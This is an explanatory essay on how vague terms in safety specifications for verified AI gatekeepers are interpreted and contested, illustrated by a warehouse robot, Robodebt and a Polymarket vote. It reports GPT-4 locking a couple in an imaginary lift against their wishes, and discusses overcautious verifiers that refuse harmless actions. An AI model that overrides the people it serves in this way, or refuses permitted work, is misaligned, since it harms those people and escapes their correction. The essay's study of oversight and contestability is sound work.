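A plan that must pass under every reading has to satisfy the strictest one. For the warehouse plan to pass at 100 cm, the mean width would have to be 123.3 cm, so the pallets would have to stand 13.3 cm further from the door. That would be feasible in most warehouses. But if one person argued for 120 cm and the verifier had to include it, the mean would have to be 143.3 cm. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because a theory that treats harmless actions as harmful can remain consistent with any amount of data. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions. In the warehouse, the safety officer might approve some real parking positions, which would rule out the readings that forbid them.

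Sometimes no action passes under every reading. Suppose the robot must clear anything that obstructs the exit but must not otherwise move employees' belongings, and somebody's bicycle leaves a gap of 90 cm. Under the 100 cm reading the robot must move the bicycle, and under the 80 cm reading it must not. Choosing the more cautious reading doesn't resolve the conflict, because each reading forbids what the other requires.

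A verdict of "undecided" lets the robot call someone, who can look at the bicycle and decide. This is probably the best answer when there is time to ask and the question doesn't come up too often. A car at 108 km/h can't wait for a reply, so its designers have to choose a fallback in advance, and that fallback will favour one reading. A warehouse that sends hundreds of plans a day to its safety officer will also need to settle the common cases in advance, or she may start to approve plans without looking. Once she decides a case, the verifier can drop the readings she rejected, so the same question won't come up again.

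### Where "undecided" ends

The boundary of "undecided" is also vague. If 100 cm is a reasonable cut-off for "obstructed", 101 cm probably is too, and there is no obvious place to stop. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. A supervaluationist can accept that "admissible" is vague and keep using the word, but a programmer has to write a program that includes or excludes each cut-off. Adding a fourth verdict for "possibly undecided" cases would create another boundary with the same problem.

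Fine later proposed a different theory, which treats vagueness as a matter of how a word applies across a range of cases, not just to a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* discusses his 2020 challenge to the possibility of a borderline case. An engineer can use several cut-offs without resolving that dispute, but she shouldn't cite the 1975 theory as a settled account of what vague words mean.

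A rough boundary can still improve on a single cut-off. If the strictest cut-off on the list is 100 cm, a planner could move the pallets inwards until the mean width was 123.3 cm. Someone who preferred 105 cm would then put the risk of obstruction at 3.4%, and the verifier wouldn't flag the plan. With 80 cm as the only cut-off, the planner could reduce the mean to 103.3 cm, and the same person would call the exit obstructed in more than half of all shifts. If the range were a little too wide, the safety officer would get some unnecessary questions, and if it were too narrow, she would never see some disputed plans.

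## Two public disputes over a machine's reading: Australian welfare debts and a prediction market

The warehouse's safety officer can settle what "obstructed" means because the verifier sends her the disputed cases. In two real disputes, the people affected had much less say in how a word was interpreted. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used software to reclaim welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, using an interpretation of "income" that government lawyers had doubted before the scheme began. In July 2025, the betting site Polymarket settled a wager on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had worn a suit, after a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token.

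Both systems did exact calculations based on a classification that people disputed. If the classification was wrong, correct arithmetic couldn't fix the result. Neither system was guaranteed-safe AI or used a world model to forecast the effects of an action, and the arithmetic was simple.

### Annual earnings and fortnightly benefits

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits fortnightly, and under the Social Security Act 1991 the amount depends on what the recipient earned in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, which was part of the Department of Human Services. Employers separately reported to the tax office what they had paid each person over the financial year.

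The scheme later known as Robodebt compared the two sets of figures. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. According to the passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The department told each recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the recipient didn't reply, or didn't give details that explained it, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period. Wherever this average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department assumed an overpayment and raised a debt, and could add a 10% penalty.

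In a simplified hypothetical case, a student's full benefit is A$400 a fortnight. She can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above that. From July to December she works, earning A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. From January to June she studies, truthfully reports zero income and receives 13 full payments.

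Her employer reports A$13,000 and lists her as employed for the whole year. Over 26 fortnights, that averages A$500. Someone earning A$500 a fortnight should receive

400 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200,

so the software finds that she received A$200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights. Her debt is A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty. Under the Act she owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight for which she claimed.

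If the employer had listed her as working only from July to December, the software would have assigned the income to the right fortnights and found no debt. If she had earned A$500 every fortnight of the year and hidden it from Centrelink, the A$2,600 debt would have been correct, but the employer would still have reported A$13,000 for the full year. The annual figure is therefore the same whether or not the student was honest. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, points out in an Austaxpolicy article that averaging is particularly unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

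Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that earnings had been steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that officials also investigated discrepancies before acting on them, and that only 7% led to a debt. Under Robodebt, an unexplained discrepancy was enough for a debt.

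Anyone with the student's payslips would agree that her income in March was zero, so part of the dispute was about missing facts and who had to supply them. But the scheme also relied on a reading of the Act. Two officials who developed the scheme told the royal commission that they saw no conflict with the law, because averaging produced a notional income for each fortnight. The section they cited allows averaging only in circumstances that it lists, and the royal commission called their reading a complete misunderstanding of the section.

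### How averaging disappeared from the Cabinet papers

The human services department ran the payments, while a separate Department of Social Services had the expertise in policy and law. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a lawyer at social services advised in 2014 that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". That year, human services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff calculated by hand, and the two differed in just over 95% of cases.

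In January 2015, social services told human services that the plan needed a change in the law. A few days later, human services sent back a draft briefing for the minister that didn't mention new legislation or use the words "smoothing", "averaging" or "apportioning". The version the minister signed in February did mention legislation, but a reader couldn't easily tell that averaging was the reason for it. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March didn't explicitly mention averaging, and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

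An engineer may write "width < 0.80" without noticing that she has interpreted a rule, but these officials had noticed the interpretation and asked for advice on it. The wording then disappeared from the documents that ministers would read. The royal commission found that one official had deliberately misled Cabinet. It could not conclude that the two non-lawyers who had developed the idea intended to mislead anyone.

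A pilot also indicated that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging, according to extracts published by Self Employed Australia. Senior managers focused on how many reviews staff completed and how much money the scheme saved. In early 2017, after recipients and staff had complained publicly, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The royal commission found that social services concealed critical information and represented the scheme as lawful. When the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, officials replied that averaging was the best available evidence and that they used it only when people had not supplied anything better.

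That reply has some merit, because a government must be able to act when somebody ignores its letters. Otherwise, dishonest claimants could keep money by staying silent. The royal commission accepted averaging where other evidence showed that the average matched the person's actual income. A recipient's confirmation of a regular wage throughout the period would be such evidence. But silence is not evidence of a regular wage. Recipients might need records going back five years, and nobody had warned them to keep any. Like a gatekeeper that refuses whatever it can't verify, the department assumed by default that recipients owed money when their cases were unresolved.

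### Hundreds of tribunal decisions

A recipient could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a government decision with its own. Terry Carney, a law professor, was a member of the first of its two tiers and had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, according to the Goulburn Post. In March 2017 he gave the first of five decisions against the scheme. He ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt and that recipients did not have to produce payslips to disprove one, as InDaily's *Legal foundation completely missing* (2023) reports.

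Other members reached similar conclusions. The royal commission counted at least 424 decisions that found averaging wrong for all or part of a debt, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging in the circumstances. The commission found that these had not considered the relevant parts of the law, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. It also found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in Carney's decisions and others like them, and carried on.

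This was possible because a first-tier decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish the decision, so the next recipient with the same argument had to start again, probably without knowing that anyone had won. An appeal to the second tier would have tested the argument more openly and at a higher level. Carney told the royal commission that the department usually "rapidly appealed" when it lost a case about a major government policy. But the department never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unenforceable.

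Losing quietly was therefore less damaging for the department than appealing and possibly losing in public. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Carney describes the only Robodebt case that had reached the second tier by that point, *Re Gosse* (2018), which the recipient brought, not the department. Centrelink had already accepted that it needed the recipient's actual fortnightly earnings, so the two sides argued over whether the debt calculated from them was too large. In early 2017 the first tier had asked the government for a written argument that the scheme was lawful, but received none that would support that claim.

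Carney was writing about his own rulings, which calls for some caution, but the royal commission's findings support his account. The problem also grew after he first ruled. The Australian Government's *Government Response* lists 220,439 reviews under the version of the scheme that ran before 2017 and 928,751 under later versions. About 81% of the reviews came after early 2017, when the objections were already public.

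The tribunal's procedure can be defended. Private hearings protect people who challenge a welfare debt, since they often have to discuss their finances and health. A first-tier member is meant to decide one case without binding anybody else, and a department may reasonably think that a particular loss depended on unusual facts. With 114 decisions in its favour, the department could even claim that the question was open, but it could then have appealed any of its 424 losses to get an answer.

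The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing only those first-tier social security decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or affect policy. It also recommended that officials alert senior staff to important cases.

### The Amato case and what followed

Deanna Amato learned that she had a robodebt when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709. Centrelink had claimed A$2,754 from her, including a penalty, and had sent its letters to an old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which brought her case to the Federal Court. Centrelink cancelled the debt in September 2019, as the case approached, but the case continued. About a week before the hearing, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful, InnovationAus reported. The government agreed to return the refund with A$92 in interest.

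The court's orders of 27 November 2019 called the conclusion that Amato owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", a phrase quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. This means that the evidence could not support the conclusion. Carney had found the same 32 months earlier. If cancelling Amato's debt had ended her case, the court would not have ruled on averaging, and the department could have continued as it had after its losses at the tribunal.

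Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, including A$746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people. The royal commission also knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

Compensation took longer. In 2021 the Federal Court approved an A$112 million class action settlement for about 648,000 people, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The money covered interest and legal costs. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, after an appeal argued that the first settlement was inadequate.

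The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That agency's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not. One had intentionally misled social services officials while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency did not refer either for prosecution, because some key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal court.

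The government has since made most of the recommended changes to the system for reviewing decisions. Carney thinks individuals now have an adequate way to correct a mistaken decision, but that the workings of a future automated scheme could still be kept secret. He also points out that only a court stopped Robodebt, and only on a point of law, and he asks what would have happened to a similar scheme that was harmful but legal. His question matters for borderline words, because a court that finds two readings reasonable has weaker grounds for calling either one irrational. Robodebt's reading lasted more than four years despite being unlawful, so a merely debatable one might last longer.

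### How Polymarket settles a bet

Polymarket's users trade shares in the answers to yes-or-no questions. When a market closes, each share in the winning answer pays $1 and shares in the losing answer pay nothing. A program on a blockchain holds the money and pays it out.

The market "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" opened on 22 May 2025. Under its rules, the answer was Yes if anyone photographed or filmed him in a suit between then and 30 June. The answer would come from a consensus of credible reporting, but the rules did not define "suit".

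The payout program can't inspect a photograph, so it relies on an oracle, a service that supplies blockchain programs with facts about the outside world. Polymarket uses one called UMA, which works as follows:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and deposits a bond.
2. For a limited time, anyone else can dispute the answer by depositing a bond too. If nobody does, the proposed answer becomes final.
3. After a first dispute, there is a new proposal. After a second, the question goes to a vote among people who hold UMA's own token.
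4. Each token counts as one vote. The program pays traders according to the result, and whoever was on the wrong side of the dispute loses their bond.

UMA also rewards voters who side with the majority and takes some tokens from those who don't.

Most questions never reach a vote, because few people will risk a bond by disputing an obvious answer. This makes the procedure quick and cheap for questions such as who won an election. When a question is borderline, both sides may be confident enough to risk a bond, and the token holders then have to decide what the disputed word means.

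Suppose a trader buys 1,000 Yes shares at 20 cents each, for $200. The trader receives $1,000 if the oracle reports Yes and nothing if it reports No. The payout program applies either answer correctly, just as a verifier can prove a bound on "obstructed" under either contractor's definition.

### The vote on the suit

At a NATO summit in late June 2025, Zelenskyy wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt instead of his usual military-style clothes, 404 Media reported. The BBC, Reuters and the *New York Post* were among the outlets that called it a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. Some bettors argued that it wasn't formal enough. They also had a precedent from May, when UMA ruled that a similar outfit he wore to meet the American vice president in Rome was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over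 Zelenskyy suit bet*.

A proposed answer of Yes met two disputes, and the question went to the token holders. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the result of the vote in the dispute of 4 July:

| Answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| No suit | 93.25% |
| Suit | 5.44% |
| Not yet | 1.30% |
| Unknown, or 50–50 | 0.02% |

The market settled as No on 8 July, two weeks after the summit. By then its trading volume had reached $242 million. It had been about $58 million when the question was already under final review, so roughly three-quarters of the trading took place while people were arguing over the answer. (Volume overstates how much people could lose, because the same share can change hands many times.)

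The jacket dispute is a clearer example of a borderline case than Robodebt because everyone had seen the same photographs, and more evidence about the jacket would not have ended the argument. UMA's procedure let voters treat the question as borderline by choosing a 50–50 result, under which every share pays 50 cents, but almost nobody voted for it. The trader with 1,000 Yes shares would have received $500 under that result.

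The ambiguous reference to credible reporting made matters worse. It could mean that the outfit was a suit if the press called it one. Voters would then only have had to read the news coverage, and the Yes side had a good case. It could also mean that the press supplied the pictures and the voters decided what to call the clothes. The rules could have prevented this ambiguity, for example by naming five outlets and requiring three of them to use the word "suit".

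UMA has handled other disputes. A market on a baseball game paid out for the Dodgers after the Astros had won 18–1, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market*. Anyone could check this factual error against the score. A $7 million market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States was more like the suit market, because traders could argue about how far negotiations had to go before they counted as a deal. It settled as Yes in March 2025 although the two countries had no official agreement, as Craig reported for DL News.

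### Who held the votes

Many traders who had bet on Yes blamed large holders of the UMA token, known as whales. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes an anonymous user who accused the whales of manipulating the vote and called the result "the biggest scam in Polymarket history". Protos attributed both disputes to large token holders.

An angry trader's accusation doesn't prove manipulation. Proof would require records of which accounts voted and how the same people had bet. But the complaint does point to a real weakness, since someone with a large bet on No could also hold UMA tokens and vote on the answer. A judge with money at stake in a case would have to step aside. The 93.25% doesn't answer the complaint, because it is a share of tokens, and nine holders with a tenth of the votes each could outvote a thousand small holders.

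UMA's supporters argue that its voters have good reason to be honest. According to a statement in Craig's article, "UMA voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules" because they benefit from the system's long-term health. If traders stopped trusting the oracle, its token would presumably lose value, and the largest holders would lose the most. This is a reasonable argument that voters will avoid obvious fraud, such as reporting the wrong winner of an election. It is weaker for borderline questions, where voters can defend either answer and their reputation may suffer little.

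Rewarding voters for siding with the majority causes a different problem. A voter who thinks the outfit is a suit, but expects most tokens to go to No, does better by voting No. The ruling in May gave everyone a reason to expect No, so the vote could have been lopsided without a conspiracy, even if many voters privately thought the question was close. Rhodes's language models had agreed more when given fuller instructions, without becoming reliably more accurate, and UMA's voters also had a financial reason to agree.

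Traders seem to have expected the result too. During the final stage, Yes shares never cost more than 20 cents, according to Polymarket Guide, which suggests that many of the loudest Yes supporters were newcomers who didn't know how UMA had ruled before. This partly defends the outcome, since anyone who had looked up the May ruling could have predicted it. It also means that by then the price measured how token holders were likely to vote rather than the chance that Zelenskyy would wear a suit.

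The dispute continued after the vote. Particle.news' *Polymarket Confirms ‘No’ Ruling on Zelenskyy Suit Wager and Faces Legal Threats* mentions organised legal challenges by bettors and an announced review of dispute procedures, but it is an automated news summary and so a weak source.

### What people could see, challenge and change

The two procedures failed people in nearly opposite ways.

| | Robodebt | Polymarket |
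|---|---|---|
| Rule | Public, in the Social Security Act | Public, on the market's page |
| How the rule was being applied | Averaging missing from the Cabinet proposal, its details long secret | "Suit" undefined, but the May ruling was known |
| Ways to object | Explain the discrepancy, then go to the tribunal or a court | Deposit a bond and dispute, or vote with tokens |
| Who decided | Independent tribunal members and judges | Token holders, who could also have bet |
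| Effect of winning | One person's debt changed, until the Amato case | The payout changed for every trader |
| Time to a final answer | More than four years | Two weeks from the summit |

A welfare recipient who reached the tribunal got an independent decision with reasons, and usually won if averaging was the issue. Winning changed nothing for other recipients. Getting to the tribunal was hard, because the recipient had to receive the letter, work out that the debt came from an average, and keep going when the department insisted it was correct. Many people must have paid without doing any of this.

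Polymarket's traders could see the question, the disputes and the vote totals as they happened, and a successful dispute would have changed the result for everyone at once. But a trader who couldn't afford many tokens had almost no influence on the vote, and arguments about tailoring mattered only if they persuaded the people who held the tokens.

The welfare debts also called for a better procedure than the bet did, because their consequences were harder to avoid. Traders chose to bet, and anyone who distrusted UMA could stay away or sell their shares, though selling during the dispute meant accepting a low price for Yes. Welfare recipients couldn't choose another department, and some had to repay the money out of the benefits they were living on. A quick vote by strangers with a stake in the result might be tolerable for a bet on clothing, but it would not be a fair way to decide whether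 somebody owes the government A$2,754.

In Australia, hundreds of reasoned decisions had little influence on later cases because hardly anyone could read them. At Polymarket, a single earlier ruling may have had too much influence, because it gave voters an answer to agree on, whether or not it was right. It also came without reasons, so someone betting on whether Zelenskyy's next outfit would count as a suit would know that two earlier ones had been rejected, but not whether the problem was the jacket, the shirt or the missing tie.

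## How a hidden reading can be exposed, audited and contested

To challenge a reading, a person has to notice it, find out where it came from and reach somebody who can change it. The table compares eight of the earlier cases on those points. The warehouse, grid and airline cases are hypothetical.

| Disputed term | Who fixed the reading | At what stage | Recorded? | Who could detect it | Who could change it |
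|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstructed" exit | An engineer | Writing the labelling function | As a number, not as a decision | Auditors of the world model | The engineer |
| "Doing nothing" on the grid | A modeller | Choosing the baseline | Perhaps only in code | Anyone able to rerun the model | The grid company |
| "Safe distance" in traffic law | The Munich researchers | Setting parameters | Values published, reasons mostly missing | Readers of the papers | Whoever adopts the formulas |
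| "Departure" in the refund policy | Language models, then whoever edits the description | Translating each exchange | Edits, though perhaps not reasons | The airline, if translations differ | The airline |
| "Right to equality" in Anthropic's principles | Each judge model | Giving each verdict | No | A developer who compares models | The developer |
| "Public peace" in German criminal law | A legal expert | Writing guidance for the model | Yes, with legal authorities | Lawyers who read the guidance | The expert, following the courts |
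| "Income" under Robodebt | Officials | Designing the scheme | In legal advice, but not in the Cabinet proposal | Lawyers, tribunal members and some recipients | The government or a court |
| "Suit" on Polymarket | Token holders | After the event | Result without reasons | Every trader | Token holders |

The people who could detect a reading often had no power to change it. Australian tribunal members understood averaging, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt. In the warehouse, the engineer could quickly change the definition but has no reason to think anyone disputes it. A gatekeeper therefore needs ways to bring readings to people's attention and a procedure for revising definitions in response to objections.

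### Cases on which two specifications differ

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. They mention the idea only in passing, but it is probably the most practical way to expose a hidden reading. In the warehouse, a solver would look for a state that one labelling function labels obstructed and the other clear. With cut-offs of 80 and 100 cm, it might return a gap of 92 cm. The safety officer and the manager can then compare their answers about that gap without reading any code.

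Some differences between definitions never affect a decision. If the robot always left two metres in front of the door, both cut-offs would lead to the same verdicts. It is more useful to search for plans that pass one specification and fail the other. A plan needs a mean width of at least 103.3 cm to pass under the 80 cm definition and at least 123.3 cm under the 100 cm definition. The verdicts differ for any plan between those widths, including tonight's, which has a mean of 110 cm. The company could also run both definitions on last month's plans and count the verdicts that change.

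The search needs a rival specification, which a second team could write without seeing the original. Language models could also argue for opposing readings. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes LexGuard, a legal AI system in which a "prosecutor" model looks for facts that support liability and a "defence" model looks for missing elements, exceptions and alternative interpretations. Each model links its facts to passages in the case description and proposes statutes that might apply. A solver then checks the proposals against the facts and a formal version of the law.

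For a gatekeeper, one model could argue that a plan breaks the safety rule and another that it complies. If their arguments depend on different definitions of the same word, the company has found a possible dispute over what that word means. But a model told to find an argument will usually find one, so somebody has to discard readings that no competent person would defend. The solver can't do this, because if the formal version of the rule already contains the 80 cm definition, the solver will apply it to both sides.

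Comparing two definitions of width also cannot reveal the pallet jack lying across the threshold, because neither definition mentions it. To find such omissions, the company would have to show people photographs or written descriptions and compare their answers with the model's labels. If people disagree, the term may be vague. If they all call one 110 cm gap obstructed and another clear, the model probably lacks a variable.

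### How far a threshold can move

A verifier can also report how much each number it used would have to change to reverse its verdict. For tonight's plan, the calculation changes one number at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Quantity | Value used | Verdict changes at | Could measurements settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for "obstructed" | 80 cm | About 86.7 cm | No |
| Permitted risk per shift | 1% | About 0.13% | No |
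| Mean width in the forecast | 110 cm | About 103.3 cm | Yes |
| Standard deviation in the forecast | 10 cm | About 12.9 cm | Yes |

The approval would still hold if the risk limit were seven times stricter, but not if the cut-off were 7 cm wider. If a manager consults staff about the rule, the cut-off therefore deserves more discussion than the 1% risk limit.

A verifier without a convenient formula can find the same point by trial. It tests a cut-off halfway between one at which it approves the plan and one at which it rejects it, then repeats this on the half where the verdict changes. Nine runs would locate a change between 80 and 120 cm to the nearest millimetre. This works because raising the cut-off can only raise the risk of obstruction.

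Testing one number at a time can miss combinations of changes that reverse the verdict. In the motorway example, two cars travelling at 108 km/h were 20 m apart, which was safe under the Munich team's 2020 values. The gap remains safe if only the follower's reaction time rises from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, or if only its braking falls from 10 to 9 m/s². If both change, the required distance is 22.1 m, so the gap is unsafe. With dozens of parameters, a verifier can't try every combination, but it could search for the smallest joint change that reverses the verdict.

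Some readings don't lie on a scale. "Doing nothing" on the grid could mean freezing the settings or handing over to the control room, with no values in between, so the verifier can only check both readings and report both verdicts. A neural network does have a cut-off score, but the safety officer would learn little from seeing it raised from 0.5 to 0.6. She would learn more from a series of pictures in which the gap narrows by a centimetre at a time, with a mark where the network's label changes.

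### Certificates that list their readings

A verifier can do these calculations and still issue a certificate containing only the final probability. An auditor would need more. A certificate for tonight's plan could have these entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | The probability that the exit is obstructed in a shift is at most 1% |
| Definition | Clear width under 80 cm, version 3 |
| Adopted by | Site engineer, with no reason given |
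| Other readings checked | Passes at 85 cm, fails at 100 cm |
| Verdict changes at | 86.7 cm |
| Decided cases used | None |
| If the check does not finish | Refuse the plan |

A small proof checker could confirm the probabilities and the 86.7 cm, but a person would have to examine the claims that the engineer had authority to define the word and that nobody defends a reading missing from the list. "No reason given" still helps an auditor find a number that somebody ought to justify.

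Part of this record could come from the tools that ARIA is funding. In the 2026 programme thesis, Ammann wants a database that stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects and keeps every branch of their history, including abandoned ones. If two people's edits conflict, the database would identify the constraint that the combination breaks. An ordinary text comparison would show only that one engineer had written 0.80 and another 1.00. The history would also help an investigator find out who changed a definition, but it would include the reason only if the engineer had entered it.

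He and colleagues point out that legislatures leave drafts, reports and debates that courts can consult when the meaning of a statute is unclear. Lawyers still argue over how to use these records. Training an AI system on written principles, as companies now do it, produces no comparable record. A sentence on why the engineer chose 80 cm would help a later reader decide whether the number should apply to self-driving pallet trucks. If she chose it because a wheelchair needs 80 cm, a truck that drives away on its own may be acceptable. If she copied the number from another site, knowing that doesn't help the reader decide.

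Secrecy can undo these improvements. ARIA wants ways to produce certificates that others can check without seeing sensitive information, and has funded a project on privacy-preserving verification. A grid company has good reasons to hide its network map from attackers. But a certificate that hid the whole world model could also hide the definition of "obstructed" or the meaning of "doing nothing". The company could instead publish the definitions and keep the data secret.

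### Decided cases as tests

An organisation can record its rulings on borderline states and test every new definition against them. Each entry would give the facts, the ruling, who made it and why. Software engineers do something similar when they turn old bugs into tests.

Suppose the safety officer rules that a 92 cm gap leaves the exit clear and that an 84 cm gap obstructs it. The engineer's 80 cm definition wrongly counts the 84 cm gap as clear, so it has to change. Any cut-off above 84 cm and up to 92 cm fits both rulings. Tonight's plan passes if the cut-off is below 86.7 cm and fails if it is above, so the best next question for the officer is about a gap close to that width. If she calls an 86 cm gap clear, the plan passes under every remaining cut-off, and if she calls an 87 cm gap obstructed, it fails under all of them.

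Decided cases can also reveal that the model is too simple. Suppose she later rules that a pallet on castors doesn't obstruct the exit when it leaves 88 cm clear, but that a tonne of bricks does when it leaves 90 cm. No single cut-off fits both rulings, because the first requires one of 88 cm or less and the second requires one above 90 cm. The engineer has to add a variable for how easily the object moves. Without the recorded cases, the engineer might have adjusted the cut-off each time somebody complained.

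A new version of the definition should reproduce every earlier ruling or list the ones it overturns and who agreed to overturn them. Otherwise, an engineer improving the sensor software could undo a decision that workers had won, and nobody would notice until the next dispute.

### What an appeal would need

He and colleagues report a conversation in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Asimov's laws of robotics, one of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good. The couple had no way to contest the model's reading of "harm", though they could reasonably have disagreed with it.

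People in that position need standing, the right to have their objection heard. In the warehouse, the manager will notice when the gatekeeper refuses a plan and can complain, but the night-shift workers who would have to use the exit may never learn that it approved one. If only the manager can appeal, the safety officer will hear only about refusals, and a series of rulings that each seem sensible could make the definition steadily more permissive.

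Workers affected by a decision also need reasons they can dispute, such as "we count a gap of 80 cm as clear", rather than just a probability of 0.0013. For a borderline case, the explanation should give the facts, the definition and the smallest change to the definition that would have reversed the decision.

An appeal may be worthless if the action goes ahead in the meantime. The robot can leave its pallets in the loading bay while the safety officer decides, and the lift can wait with its doors open. But waiting can sometimes do more harm than acting. If the grid controller has to wait for a ruling before it cuts off 2,000 homes, the whole region may lose power. The designers therefore have to decide in advance which actions an objection stops and what the system does instead.

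Whoever hears the appeal shouldn't have written the definition or stand to gain from the answer. Polymarket's token holders did stand to gain whenever they had also bet on the outcome. A safety officer employed by the company may be independent enough for everyday disputes about pallets, but after an injury an outside inspector would be more credible. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes borrowing from the law of agency, under which an employee must sometimes ask the employer for clarification. That would bring some borderline cases to a person before anyone had to appeal, but that person would be the one giving the orders, so it protects the warehouse's owner better than its workers.

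Finally, a ruling has to bind later versions of the system. He and colleagues list several limits that American law places on interpretation, including the duty to follow precedent and review by higher courts, and find little like them in AI training. Recorded cases could serve as precedent if the ruling changes the labelling function and doesn't just reverse a single verdict. A higher body would also need the power to overturn bad precedents, because the procedure would otherwise preserve mistakes more reliably than an engineer working from memory.

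The legal practice of striking down vague laws does not transfer well to safety rules. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and He and colleagues suggest a similar doctrine for the principles that govern AI. Striking down a vague criminal law protects people from punishment, but deleting a vague safety rule would leave the exit with no protection. A gatekeeper's reviewers would do better to keep the rule in force under an interim definition and order its owner to write a clearer one.

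### Existing rights to an explanation and a challenge

Danielle Citron proposed several of these safeguards in *Technological Due Process* (2008), after studying the software that American agencies used to run public benefits. Programmers in Colorado had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's system. Citron argues that a programmer who translates policy into code can change the policy without the public notice and comment that new rules normally require. Her remedies include testing the software, publishing its source code and keeping an audit trail of the rules behind each decision. Officials who hear appeals would also have to explain how much they relied on the computer's output.

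An audit trail would make many hidden readings visible to the person appealing. It wouldn't have been enough to stop Robodebt, because tribunal members had already identified averaging hundreds of times. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. They classify such rights by whether the law sets out an exact procedure or only a general standard, and by whether it gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right that the decision must respect. A substantive right often doesn't settle cases that involve borderline words. For example, a right to an "unobstructed" exit doesn't settle how to treat a 92 cm gap, so the fairness of the result depends heavily on the procedure.

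European law already gives people a limited right to contest automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company relies on a contract or explicit consent to make such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. A statute that authorises such a decision must provide suitable safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) that a credit score can itself count as the decision when a lender draws heavily on it, so a company can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off the result.

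In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The same court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It also suggested that the explanation could include how far different data would have changed the result. Such a comparison resembles the threshold calculation, but it varies the facts about the person and keeps the definitions fixed. A student with a robodebt would learn that lower earnings would have meant a lower debt, but not that the software had misread "income".

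Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. It excludes the annex's entry on critical infrastructure, so a person whose home lost power couldn't use it to get an explanation of the grid controller's decision. Article 86 might also not have covered Robodebt's averaging, since the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people.

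Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026. But the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only if a system is high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can demand under it before then.

All these rights concern decisions about an individual. A plan to park pallets is not such a decision, even though a bad plan could kill somebody. Workplace safety law may protect night-shift workers in other ways, but neither Article 22 nor Article 86 gives them a right to dispute the 80 cm.

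### Whether explicit specifications help democratic oversight

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that concrete specifications make democratic oversight easier. They point to other safety-critical industries, where developers have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures and regulators can challenge them. The traffic formulas support this claim, because anyone who reads the Munich papers can find the 0.3-second reaction time, change it and see which gaps are no longer safe.

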